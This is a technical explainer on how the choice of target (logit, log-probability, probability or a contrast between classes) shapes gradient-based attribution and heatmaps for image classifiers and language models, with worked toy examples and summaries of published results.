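# Choosing what an explanation of a neural network explains: class scores, hidden units or behaviors

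## What is explained and what gets the credit

A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or a row of numbers for each word, and transforms them through layers of multiplication and addition. It outputs other numbers, for instance one score for each kind of object it can classify. Training sets the network's weights from examples, and nobody writes its rules by hand, so the people who use it can see its answer but usually have little idea why it gave that answer. Attribution methods are one family of techniques for finding out. They take a single number that the network has computed and divide the credit for it among the things that went into it, such as pixels, words, internal components and sometimes training examples.

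Someone has to choose the number to be explained, called the target. Most explanations of image classifiers use the score of the class the network predicted. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) includes the choice in its notation, writing the contribution of input feature $i$ as $R_i^c$, where $c$ is the "target neuron". Changing $c$ may change every feature's contribution, even for the same picture and the same network.

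### Numbers that can serve as targets

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, its logit. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, read such a score as the amount of evidence for or against the class; the highest score wins. Softmax turns the logits $\ell_1, \ell_2, \ldots$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}}$$

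Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, where tokens are the words and word fragments that make up its input and output. Softmax then turns these logits into the probability of each token coming next.

A hidden unit is a single number computed between a network's input and output, such as the output of one neuron. The units of a layer together form a vector of activations, $v$. A concept may not correspond to any single unit, so researchers also look for a direction, which is a vector $\theta$ with as many entries as $v$ whose dot product $\theta \cdot v$ is large when the concept is present. One common way to find $\theta$ is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label such as "toxic" from the activations.

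A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a great many directions at once, without labels. It is a second, smaller network that copies a layer's activations by way of an intermediate list of numbers, most of which training pushes to zero. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), slightly adapted,

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,v + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat v = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}},$$

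where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $\hat v$ is the copy. The entries of $a$ are the SAE's latents, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ contributes to the copy. The hope is that each latent stands for something a person can name. "Sparse" describes the typical latent and there are exceptions: *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) deals with latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, in some cases more than 50%.

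### Three computations on a small function

The running example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, where $f = 1$. How much of that 1 is due to $x_1$?

The most direct way to measure how much a part contributes is ablation. You remove the part, usually by setting it to zero, run the function again and record how far the target falls. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the product of $x_1$ and $x_2$ from 1 to 0, so $x_1$ gets a score of 1, and so does $x_2$. The scores add up to 2, although the product was only 1, because removing either input reduces the product to 0. With images, ablation often means covering a patch with gray, and the result depends on the size of the patch. In one picture that Ancona and colleagues tried, the map focused on the main subject only with the larger patches. Ablation is also slow because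 each part requires a separate run.

Gradient times input replaces the runs with a slope. The score of input $i$ is

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

and one backward pass through a network gives the slopes for all inputs together. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order approximation of what would happen if the input were zero. It is, in other words, a cheap estimate of ablation. For $x_1 x_2$ the estimate is exact: the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2 = 1$, and the scores are again 1 and 1.

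The estimate can also fail completely. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ no credit, even though setting $x$ to zero would change the output from 1 to 0. Slopes in large networks are noisy as well. When Samek and colleagues fed successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell to VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, the gradient for "barbell" fluctuated much faster than the prediction.

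Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy is Integrated Gradients. Choose a baseline $x'$ that stands for "nothing there" (a black image, say), walk in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and average the slope along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the product with baseline $(0, 0)$, both inputs equal $\alpha$ throughout the walk. The slope with respect to $x_1$ is therefore $\alpha$, which averages ½, so each input gets a credit of ½. In the flat example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the walk and 0 over the second. Its average is ½, and multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1. In both cases the credits add up exactly to the change in the target, $f(x) - f(x')$. This property, called completeness, holds for Integrated Gradients in general. In a real network, a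 sum approximates the integral, and 20 to 300 evaluations are usually enough.

Completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline. If the baseline moves to $(1, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ nothing and $x_2$ all the credit, because only $x_2$ changes between the baseline and the input, and the scores still add up. Sarpong and Commey count the answers from both baselines as correct, each for its own comparison, and conclude that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions. Ancona and colleagues prove that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of these methods can score features so that, for every group of features, the scores add up to the effect of removing that group. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) cite a theorem that any method that is both complete and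 linear can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to local changes in its input. They still use gradient times input and Integrated Gradients as baseline methods for language models, scoring neurons, attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) and SAE latents instead of pixels.

### The target, the credited parts and the method

Three decisions have now gone into every score: which number to explain, which parts may receive credit for it, and how to compute the shares. People often run them together, and a slightly larger function shows why that is a mistake. Let $u = x_1 x_2$ be a hidden unit and let $\ell = 3u + x_1$ be the logit of some class. At $(1, 1)$ the unit is 1 and the logit is 4. With zero as the baseline throughout:

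| Target | Credited parts | Method | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| logit $\ell$ | inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ | Integrated Gradients | 2.5 and 1.5 |
| logit $\ell$ | inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ | ablation | 4 and 3 |
| logit $\ell$ | hidden unit $u$ | ablation | 3 |
| hidden unit $u$ | inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ | Integrated Gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Switching between Integrated Gradients and ablation changes the sizes of the scores, while changing the target from the logit to the hidden unit changes what the scores explain. $x_1$ matters more than $x_2$ to the class logit, but both matter equally to the hidden unit.

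The research literature is clearer about what gets the credit and how it is assigned than about what is being explained. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, arrange dozens of methods in a grid by what gets the credit (input features, training data or model components) and by technique (perturbation, gradients or linear approximation). In every cell, the thing explained is the model's output $f(x)$. This simplification is reasonable for a classifier with one obvious output but poor for a language model. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, asks researchers to state separately the score, the output it belongs to and the features eligible for credit, among other things.

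The hidden unit $u$ appears in the table twice, once receiving credit for the logit and once as a target whose own value is credited to the inputs. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020), a software library, has separate functions for the two roles. "Layer attribution" credits the units of a layer for the output, while "neuron attribution" credits the inputs for one unit. The names are easy to swap, and the mistake would not be visible in the resulting pictures. *ADAG* (2026), a system in which a language model describes neurons in words, also separates the roles. It uses one prompt to get a description of the text that makes a neuron fire and another to get a description of the continuations the neuron contributes to.

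Researchers often want to know both which hidden units influenced an output and which pixels influenced those units. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) started from a photograph that VGG16 had correctly labeled as a sports car and ranked the units of a middle layer by their influence on the output for that label. They then measured the influence of the pixels on each of the top two units. The influential pixels lay on a wheel and on the side of the car. Explaining the most active units instead would have been risky because, as they point out, a unit can be highly active on an image without contributing to the prediction.

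### A formula with three parameters

Leino and colleagues also wrote the choices down formally. Their measure takes a quantity of interest $f$, which is the target; a distribution of interest $P$ over inputs; and a slice $s$, which cuts the network in two at some layer. The part before the cut, $h$, turns an input $x$ into activations $z = h(x)$. The part after it, $g$, turns the activations into the target, so that $f(x) = g(h(x))$. The influence of unit $j$ at the cut is

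$$\chi_j^s(f, P) = \int_{\mathcal X} \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{h(x)} P(x)\, dx.$$

This is how steeply the target rises with unit $j$ at the activations each input produces, averaged over the inputs with weights given by $P$.

The quantity of interest determines what is explained. The score for "cat" is used to explain why the network leans toward "cat", and the cat score minus the dog score is used to explain how it tells cats from dogs. The distribution determines which inputs the explanation covers, such as one photograph, all photographs of cats, or the whole dataset. For one photograph, the formula reduces to the plain gradient. The slice is the point where the network is cut, and it determines what gets the credit. If the cut is at the very start, credit goes to pixels, and if it is later, credit goes to hidden units.

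The small network from the table shows the effect of $P$. The slope of $\ell$ with respect to $x_1$ is $3x_2 + 1$. If $P$ contains only the point $(1, 1)$, the influence of $x_1$ is 4. If $P$ is uniform over the line from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the influence is 2.5, which equals the Integrated Gradients score because $x_1$ changes by 1 along the line. If we cut the network after the hidden unit, the influence of $u$ is 3 for any $P$.

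Whether pixels or hidden units get the credit also matters in practice. On five classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, Leino and colleagues switched off pixels or hidden units in order of influence and tracked the drop in the class output. For hidden units, a single ranking averaged over the class worked almost as well as a separate ranking for each image. This was not true for pixels, which makes sense because a wheel can appear anywhere in the frame, while the same hidden unit can detect it in every image.

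The formula used by Leino and colleagues measures influence, meaning how sensitive the target is to each input. Attribution, in the strict sense, divides the target's value among the inputs. In a linear example adapted from Ancona and colleagues, final capital is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, and someone puts 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second. The second investment has far more influence, since each extra unit of money there returns 10, but the first accounts for 105,000 of the final capital and the second for only 10,000. Influence scores need not add up to the target, and Leino and colleagues reject the requirement that they should. They also object that Integrated Gradients may use inputs unlike anything in the data, where a network's behavior is unpredictable. They suspect that both kinds of measure are useful, which seems right, since influence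 helps with changing an output and attribution helps with accounting for it.

### One picture and one sentence

Two example inputs are a still of the athlete lifting the barbell and a text prompt from *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026). The prompt reports that a harassment complaint included a certain toxic quote, then breaks off after "The platform", and the model may continue with "removed". The questions below all keep the same network and input until the last row, which needs many inputs.

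| Target | Question about the picture | Question about the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| One logit | What counts as evidence for "barbell"? | What makes "removed" a likely next word? |
| Difference of two logits | What favors "barbell" over "dumbbell"? | What favors "removed" over "ignored"? |
| A hidden unit | What makes this unit fire, whether or not the label depends on it? | Which words make this neuron fire? |
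| A direction | What makes the gym setting detectable inside the network? | What makes the toxicity of the quote detectable inside the model? |
| A measure over whole outputs or many inputs | What does the network rely on across all weightlifting photographs? | What makes the model repeat insults across a thousand such reports? |

Palit and colleagues found that two of these targets depend on largely different internal features, even on the same prompts. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, they traced which features fed the next-token logit and which fed a toxicity direction. Switching off the features found only in the toxicity trace cut the average toxicity score from 102.5 to 41.3 and changed none of the predicted tokens. Switching off those found only in the logit trace changed every predicted token and left the toxicity score at 101.8. The traces also shared some features, and switching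 these off lowered the toxicity score by 66 and changed 38% of the tokens. The separation was weaker for a truthfulness direction, where switching off the features found only in its own trace changed a quarter of the predicted tokens.

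## A single class: logit, log-probability or probability

When a network labels a photograph "convertible", the obvious thing to explain is its score for that class. That score can be the logit, the probability that softmax computes from the logits, or the logarithm of that probability, which most classifiers are trained to maximize for the correct class. All three rank the classes in the same order for any one photograph, but their gradients differ, and many attribution methods use gradients. The same feature can therefore matter a great deal to the logit and hardly at all to the probability.

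### Three gradients

Let $z_c$ be the logit of class $c$ (the $\ell_c$ of the softmax formula), $p_c$ its probability, and $\nabla$ the gradient, meaning the list of slopes with respect to every input. The gradient of the logit is simply $\nabla z_c$, and the other classes play no part in it. They enter with the log-probability, since taking the logarithm of softmax gives

$$\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

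The slope of the last term is an average of all the logits' slopes, weighted by the classes' probabilities, so

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j.$$

The probability is $e^{\log p_c}$, and the chain rule multiplies the previous result by $p_c$:

$$\nabla p_c = p_c\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j\Big).$$

Because the probabilities add up to one, the part in brackets also equals $\sum_{j \neq c} p_j(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_j)$. Each term compares class $c$ with one rival, weighted by that rival's probability. If the network gives class $c$ a probability of 0.999, the rivals' weights sum to 0.001, and the gradients of the probability and the log-probability are both tiny. The network may still depend on its input, but the log-probability is so close to its maximum of zero that a small change to the input can barely move it. The gradient of the probability also vanishes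 when $p_c$ is close to zero, while the gradient of the log-probability does not.

### Wheels and a soft roof

Suppose a toy classifier has two input features, wheels and a soft roof, both equal to 1 for the photograph in question. Its three logits are

$$z_{\text{convertible}} = 4\cdot\text{wheels} + 2\cdot\text{roof}, \qquad z_{\text{sports car}} = 4\cdot\text{wheels}, \qquad z_{\text{dog}} = 0.$$

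These come to 6, 4 and 0, and softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002.

Gradient times input on the convertible logit gives the wheels a score of 4 and the roof a score of 2. For the log-probability, we subtract from each slope the probability-weighted average of that feature's slopes across the three classes. The wheels' score falls to $4 - 3.991 = 0.009$ and the roof's to $2 - 0.88 \times 2$, or about 0.24, so the roof now scores higher. The wheels raise the convertible and sports car logits equally, so they favor the convertible only over the dog, which was already very unlikely. The roof favors the convertible over the sports car, the only serious alternative.

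Both answers make sense, since wheels are good evidence that the picture shows a convertible and the roof is decisive. But the log-probability scores are too small as estimates of the effect of removing each feature. Removing the wheels lowers the probability of "convertible" from 0.88 to 0.79 and its logarithm by 0.11, twelve times the estimate. Removing the roof feature lowers the logarithm by 0.57, against an estimate of 0.24. Gradient times input measured the slope in a flat region, and removing either feature takes the network out of that region. The scores still rank the two features correctly, with the roof above the wheels.

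### The part of a logit that softmax cancels

If we add a third feature, sky, also equal to 1, and add $10\cdot\text{sky}$ to every logit, the logits become 16, 14 and 10. This multiplies every exponential in the softmax by $e^{10}$, which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. The same is true for any other photograph. But the logit explanation gives the sky 10, the wheels 4 and the roof 2, which implies that the network called the picture a convertible mainly because of the sky, even though the sky has no effect on the label. The log-probability explanation gives the sky $10 - 10 = 0$.

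Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, state the general result. Take any function $g(x)$ of the input and add it to every logit:

$$\tilde z_i(x) = z_i(x) + g(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tilde p_i(x) = p_i(x), \qquad \nabla \tilde z_i(x) = \nabla z_i(x) + \nabla g(x).$$

The logit gradients can take any value while the classifier stays the same. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own", and note that much heatmap research relies on them.

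Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, showed how this can affect Grad-CAM, a popular way of making heatmaps. Grad-CAM works on a late layer of an image network, where each channel is a coarse grid of its activity across the image. It weights each channel by the average slope of the target with respect to that channel's cells, adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part. Lerma and Lucas added one connection to VGG19, a standard image classifier. The connection sums the activations in the upper-left cell of the last pooling layer across all channels, multiplies the sum by 10 and adds the result to every logit.

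The altered network made the same predictions as the original. When Lerma and Lucas used Grad-CAM to explain the logit for "soccer ball", the heatmap moved from the ball to the upper-left corner. The heatmap for the "maze" logit, which had highlighted the lines drawn on the grass in the same picture, moved to that corner too, as did the one for a picture of a dog. Heatmaps for the probabilities did not change. Further training would not repair the network, because the loss depends only on the probabilities, which the extra connection does not affect. Lerma and Lucas suggest that someone with access to a model repository could use the trick to undermine confidence in a model, and that users would find it hard to notice.

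The problem also arises in ordinary training, which leaves the part of the logits shared by all classes undetermined. In *How to Probe* (2025), Gairola, Böhle and colleagues froze pretrained image networks and trained only a final classification layer on top. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class in this layer shifts all the logits of a picture equally, so infinitely many layers fit the data equally well. Gairola and colleagues compared two equivalent layers on grids of pictures from different classes, measuring how much of the positive credit for a class fell on the picture that belonged to it. One layer scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%, although both make the same prediction for every input.

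They then replaced the usual loss with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and so penalizes a shift that raises all the classes together. For conventional networks, they made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backward through the network one layer at a time. The share of credit on the right picture rose from 52% to 92% for a network pretrained with the DINO method and from 19% to 51% for CLIP, a network pretrained on pictures with captions. The two losses also differ in other ways, so their treatment of shifts may not account for the whole gain. Gradient times input and Grad-CAM did not improve consistently on conventional networks.

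In real networks, the part that the logits share may reflect recognizable properties of the image. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, a 2021 paper that reconstructs images from their logits, found that contrast and sharpness appear as an offset common to the logits, and that making an image brighter or darker shifts the logits of a network trained to be robust. An explanation of a logit may therefore give some credit to whatever makes an image sharp, as it does to the sky in the toy example.

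A shift can also change a logit's sign. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) points out that softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a positive score need not be evidence for a class, nor a negative one evidence against it. Reading logits as amounts of evidence requires some further reason to think that zero means "no evidence". (Reward models that learn from comparisons between responses have a similar freedom.)

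### Why logit maps look sensible anyway

If the logit gradients could be anything, it is odd that in standard networks they so often pick out the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation is that a classifier contains an implicit model of what its inputs look like. Treat the exponentials of the logits as unnormalized probabilities of finding picture $x$ together with label $i$:

$$p(x, y = i) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{Z},$$

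where $Z$ is a constant that makes everything add up to one. Working out the probability of the label given the picture from this formula brings back softmax. If all classes are equally common, it also follows that

$$\nabla z_i(x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y = i).$$

The logit gradient is therefore the direction in which the picture becomes more typical of class $i$. The extra $10\cdot\text{sky}$ amounts to assuming that pictures with sky are common whatever else they show, which changes how likely the picture is but not its label.

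Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that logit maps look better the more closely the implicit model matches real pictures. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. One version used score matching, a training objective that pulls the gradients of the implicit model toward those of the real data. Another pushed the implicit model away from the data, and a third penalized large gradients. They then generated pictures from each network by changing random inputs until a class logit was high, and checked whether a separately trained classifier recognized them.

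| Version of the network | Test accuracy | Generated pictures recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Pushed away from the data | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The quality of the explanations followed the same broad pattern. Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that each network's gradients marked as least important and measured how well accuracy held up. The networks with score matching or a gradient penalty did best, and the one pushed away from the data did worst. Those networks might just be more robust to missing pixels, so Srinivas and Fleuret also used the gradients of all four networks to choose pixels for the standard network alone. The gradients from the score-matching and gradient-penalty networks explained the standard network better than its own gradients did.

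This supports the hypothesis, but Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why the gradient penalty, which is not meant to model the data, produced more recognizable pictures than score matching. Smoother gradients could be part of what makes both networks easier to explain.

If the hypothesis is right and a logit map looks convincing because it shows what a typical convertible looks like, its appearance is no evidence that the classifier relies on the highlighted parts to tell convertibles from sports cars. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation, or failing that, recommend using them only on networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty. They also warn about a common test of heatmaps, in which researchers delete pixels and track the logit, because this measures the implicit model too. Tracking the probability or the accuracy instead avoids this problem.

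Log-probabilities also have weaknesses. Srinivas and Fleuret add a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss, which is minus the log-probability of the correct class. This hardly changes the loss but can change its gradient enormously. On confident predictions the true gradient is close to zero, so even a little noise from training can be larger than the gradient itself.

### The dispute over which score to use

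In a second paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas argue for probabilities based on what training optimizes. The loss for a correctly labeled picture depends on the probability of one class, so the gradient of that probability captures a feature's whole effect on the loss. Capturing that effect with logits would require the logits of all the classes. Lerma and Lucas add that two training runs could end in equivalent classifiers whose logit gradients rank the same two hidden units in opposite orders. They also reject the view that logits are the real output and softmax only a convenient way to display it, because training would then need target values for the logits, and even the loss functions that take logits as input apply softmax internally.

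Probabilities also help when a picture contains more than one kind of object. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves that Grad-CAM's map for a probability, before it discards negative values, combines its maps for the logits:

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left(E_c^{\text{logit}} - E_k^{\text{logit}}\right).$$

This has the same form as the bracketed gradient above, with heatmaps in place of slopes. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlights the dog, a boxer. The probability map subtracts the map for "boxer", leaving the cat highlighted. A 2025 reproduction study, *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"*, likewise concluded that explanations starting from the softmax output are more relevant to the prediction, and extended the approach to vision transformers.

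The main argument for logits is that they do not saturate. One of Cai's pictures shows an axolotl, which ResNet-18 recognizes with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The probabilities of the other classes are then so small that the sum in the formula vanishes, and the probability map misses the animal, which the logit map finds. The same problem arises in language models because many tokens are almost certain given the text before them. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), a method that divides credit among a language model's components, uses logits for this reason. Its linear approximation of softmax also introduces error, which at the final softmax would spread through the entire network.

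Explaining logits also works better in some tests where researchers know the right answer. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers to output a chosen class whenever a certain pattern appears. An explanation of that class should point to the pattern. Methods based on plain gradients and methods that integrate gradients along a path both located more of the pattern when they explained logits.

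Yang and colleagues also replaced the highest-ranked pixels with pixels from the clean picture and checked whether the trigger still worked. Here the path methods again did better with logits, plain gradients gave mixed results, and Grad-CAM and a related method did better with probabilities. The differences shrank on datasets with more classes. Planted triggers are designed to determine the prediction, with success rates of up to 100%, so these networks may often have been in the confident range where probability gradients are weakest.

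These results contradict the advice from Lerma and Lucas. They recommend logits for Grad-CAM, because its single gradient can vanish, and probabilities for path methods such as Integrated Gradients, which also use gradients from points where the network is less confident. Yang and colleagues found that the opposite pairing worked better. Their evidence is stronger because they took measurements on three datasets, while Lerma and Lucas rely on derivations and a few example pictures. Users normally rescale a Grad-CAM heatmap to a fixed range of brightness, so a small overall factor does no harm unless it makes the numbers too small to compute reliably, as with the axolotl. Otherwise, subtracting the rivals' maps only improves the heatmap, which explains why probabilities worked better for Grad-CAM.

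The finding about path methods is harder to reconcile with theory. Integrated Gradients is based partly on the principle that two networks that always give the same outputs should get the same explanation. Lerma and Lucas point out that the method breaks this principle when it explains logits, because equivalent classifiers can have different logits. A good score on planted triggers does not remove that objection, but it suggests that the arbitrary part of the logits did little damage to the explanations of those networks.

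### Scores that try to combine the advantages

Cai's solution is to add the logit to the log-probability. The resulting map highlights both the cat and the axolotl, because the logit keeps the map from vanishing and the log-probability directs it away from rival classes. But shifting all the logits also shifts this sum, so the altered VGG19 would make this map misleading too.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, trace credit backward through language models and use another remedy. They subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary from the logit of the token in question. A shift common to all tokens then cancels, and there is no ceiling to flatten the slope. Applied to the toy classifier with the sky term, gradient times input gives these scores:

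| Target for "convertible" | Sky | Wheels | Soft roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Log-probability | 0 | 0.009 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0 | 0.008 | 0.21 |
| Logit plus log-probability | 10 | 4.009 | 2.24 |
| Logit minus average logit | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Subtracting the average gives only a rough measure of how far a component raises the token's probability, although Chen and colleagues say the resulting score measures this. The log-probability weights each rival by its probability, while the plain average weights all rivals equally. The wheels' score recovers to 1.33 because an advantage over the dog counts as much as an advantage over the sports car. In a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, nearly all the rivals are words the model would never have produced at that point. The adjusted logit is still a sensible target, but it explains what favors the token over the average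 word, and the close competitor has little effect on it.

### The same gradient at a point, different scores along a path

The gradients of the log-probability and the probability differ only by the positive factor $p_c$, which is the same for every feature, so any method that uses the gradient at a single point ranks features identically for both. In the table, the wheels get about 3.5% of the credit with either one. When Lerma and Lucas tried log-probabilities with Grad-CAM, the maps were almost indistinguishable from those for probabilities. The maps differed visibly with a variant of Grad-CAM that integrates gradients along a path.

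The reason is that $p_c$ changes along the path. Suppose that each part $i$ adds $C_{ij}$ to logit $j$, and that a path scales all the parts up together from zero at $t = 0$ to their full size at $t = 1$. Integrated Gradients then gives part $i$ the following credit for the probability of class $c$:

$$\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_c(t)\Big(C_{ic} - \sum_j p_j(t)\, C_{ij}\Big)\, dt.$$

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) derives this form for attention weights, which are also softmax outputs. Leaving out the first factor, $p_c(t)$, gives the credit for the log-probability. The probability therefore gives extra weight to later parts of the path, where the class is already likely, and a feature that has its effect early gets a smaller share of the credit.

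For the convertible, the path starts from a picture with no wheels and no roof, in which each class has a probability of one third. Integrated Gradients gives the wheels 0.31 and the roof 0.66 on the log-probability, and 0.15 and 0.39 on the probability. The wheels' share is therefore 32% on the log-probability and 28% on the probability. Both are far above the 3.5% from the gradient at the photograph itself, because the dog class still has substantial probability near the start of the path, and adding the wheels lowers it. The difference between 32% and 28% does not change the order of the two features, but a difference of that size could easily change the order of dozens of tokens with similar scores.

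Nguyen measured the effect in OLMoE, an open language model, with 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset. For each token of the model's answers, Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to score the prompt tokens three times, once each for the answer token's logit, log-probability and probability. Nguyen then compared the resulting rankings by how many of the top five tokens they shared and by their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

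| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The gradients of probability and log-probability are proportional at any single point, but these two scores agreed least of all once Integrated Gradients had averaged their gradients over a path. On average, more than half of the five most important prompt tokens changed when one score replaced the other as the target.

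Some of this disagreement may be numerical error. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, and the selection can switch abruptly along the integration path, which gradients don't capture. Integrated Gradients scores should add up to the change in the target, but Nguyen found a median discrepancy of 47% on this model, even with 200 steps. The rankings were still informative. When Nguyen deleted prompt and answer tokens in order of their logit scores, this order beat random orderings for 91% of the answer tokens. It is unknown how much of the gap between log-probability and probability would remain with exact integration.

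The order of features can also change in much simpler models. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, a 2021 paper, compared explanations of a decision-tree model's probability and its log-odds, and found that the most important features came out in a different order. Log-odds are the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ and play the role of the logit when there are two classes. The paper does not treat either order as the correct one. The model computes log-odds directly, while probabilities are often easier to communicate.

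## One answer rather than another

To explain why a network answered "convertible" rather than "sports car", the target has to involve both classes. The usual choice is a contrast target: the logit of the answer given, $a$, minus the logit of some other answer, $b$, which is the foil. Both logits pass through the same softmax, so the difference is also the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

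$$z_a - z_b = \log \frac{p_a}{p_b}.$$

Much of the dispute over logits and log-probabilities disappears here, because subtracting either pair gives the same number. Anything that the two logits share disappears as well. If both contain an extra function $g(x)$ of the input, then

$$(z_a + g) - (z_b + g) = z_a - z_b,$$

and the gradient of $g$ cancels in the same way. In the toy classifier of the last section, the sky therefore gets no credit for "convertible" over "sports car". The wheels get none either, although against "dog" they would get 4. So a score of zero in a contrast does not mean that the network ignores a feature, which may still do a great deal to rule out other answers.

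The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen pointed out in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam, rather than someone else, ate it, why he ate the apple rather than another fruit, or why he ate it rather than leaving it alone. Peter Lipton, in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), called what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. For Lipton, a good answer cites something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the history of the foil. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) applies the idea to text classifiers. In its example, a classifier labels a short biography of a dentist, and the reason it chooses "dentist" rather than "accountant" may differ from the reason it chooses "dentist" rather than "surgeon".

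### What a foil changes in a picture

Leino and colleagues returned to the photograph whose "sports car" label they had traced to a wheel and the side of the car. Using the same network, VGG16, and the same middle layer, they subtracted the score for "convertible" from the score for "sports car". The most influential unit now responded to the car's hard top. They repeated the comparison on a set of photographs labeled "sports car", this time looking for the most influential feature map, a group of units that detect one pattern at different places. In most of the pictures, it highlighted the top of the car. The images were judged by eye, but a working contrast should shift influence from parts that all cars have to the part that a convertible lacks, as happened here.

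Leino and colleagues subtracted softmax probabilities instead of logits. The choice matters when the network is almost certain of its answer and the foil is not the second most likely class. The foil's probability is then so small that subtracting it changes little, and the result is close to an explanation of the answer's probability alone. A difference of logits counts the foil's logit as much as the answer's, however unlikely the foil is.

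Taking rival classes into account can also turn credit negative. One picture shows a passenger car and a locomotive, which often appear together in photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation on the "passenger car" logit gives positive credit to both vehicles. If the target is the log-odds of "passenger car", which compare its probability with that of everything else, the credit for the locomotive becomes negative, because the locomotive is evidence for a rival class and so makes "passenger car" less probable.

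### Checking that a heatmap depends on its target

Some attribution methods produce nearly the same map whichever class they explain, so a foil is of little use with them. The grid-pointing game, which Gairola and colleagues used to compare their final layers, can reveal this. Each class in a grid of photographs becomes the target in turn, and the score is the share of that class's positive attribution that falls on its own photograph.

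A method that ignored its target would draw the same map for all four targets in a two-by-two grid, so its average score would be exactly 0.25. In *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps*, Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) ran this test on 12,500 such grids with ResNet50, a common image classifier. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, scored only 0.35. Gradient times input scored 0.40, Integrated Gradients 0.42 and Grad-CAM 0.72.

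Grad-CAM has an advantage in this comparison because it starts from a late layer, where the network has already done most of the computation needed to recognize objects. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, applied methods to the same layers and found that some of the apparent differences between them disappeared.

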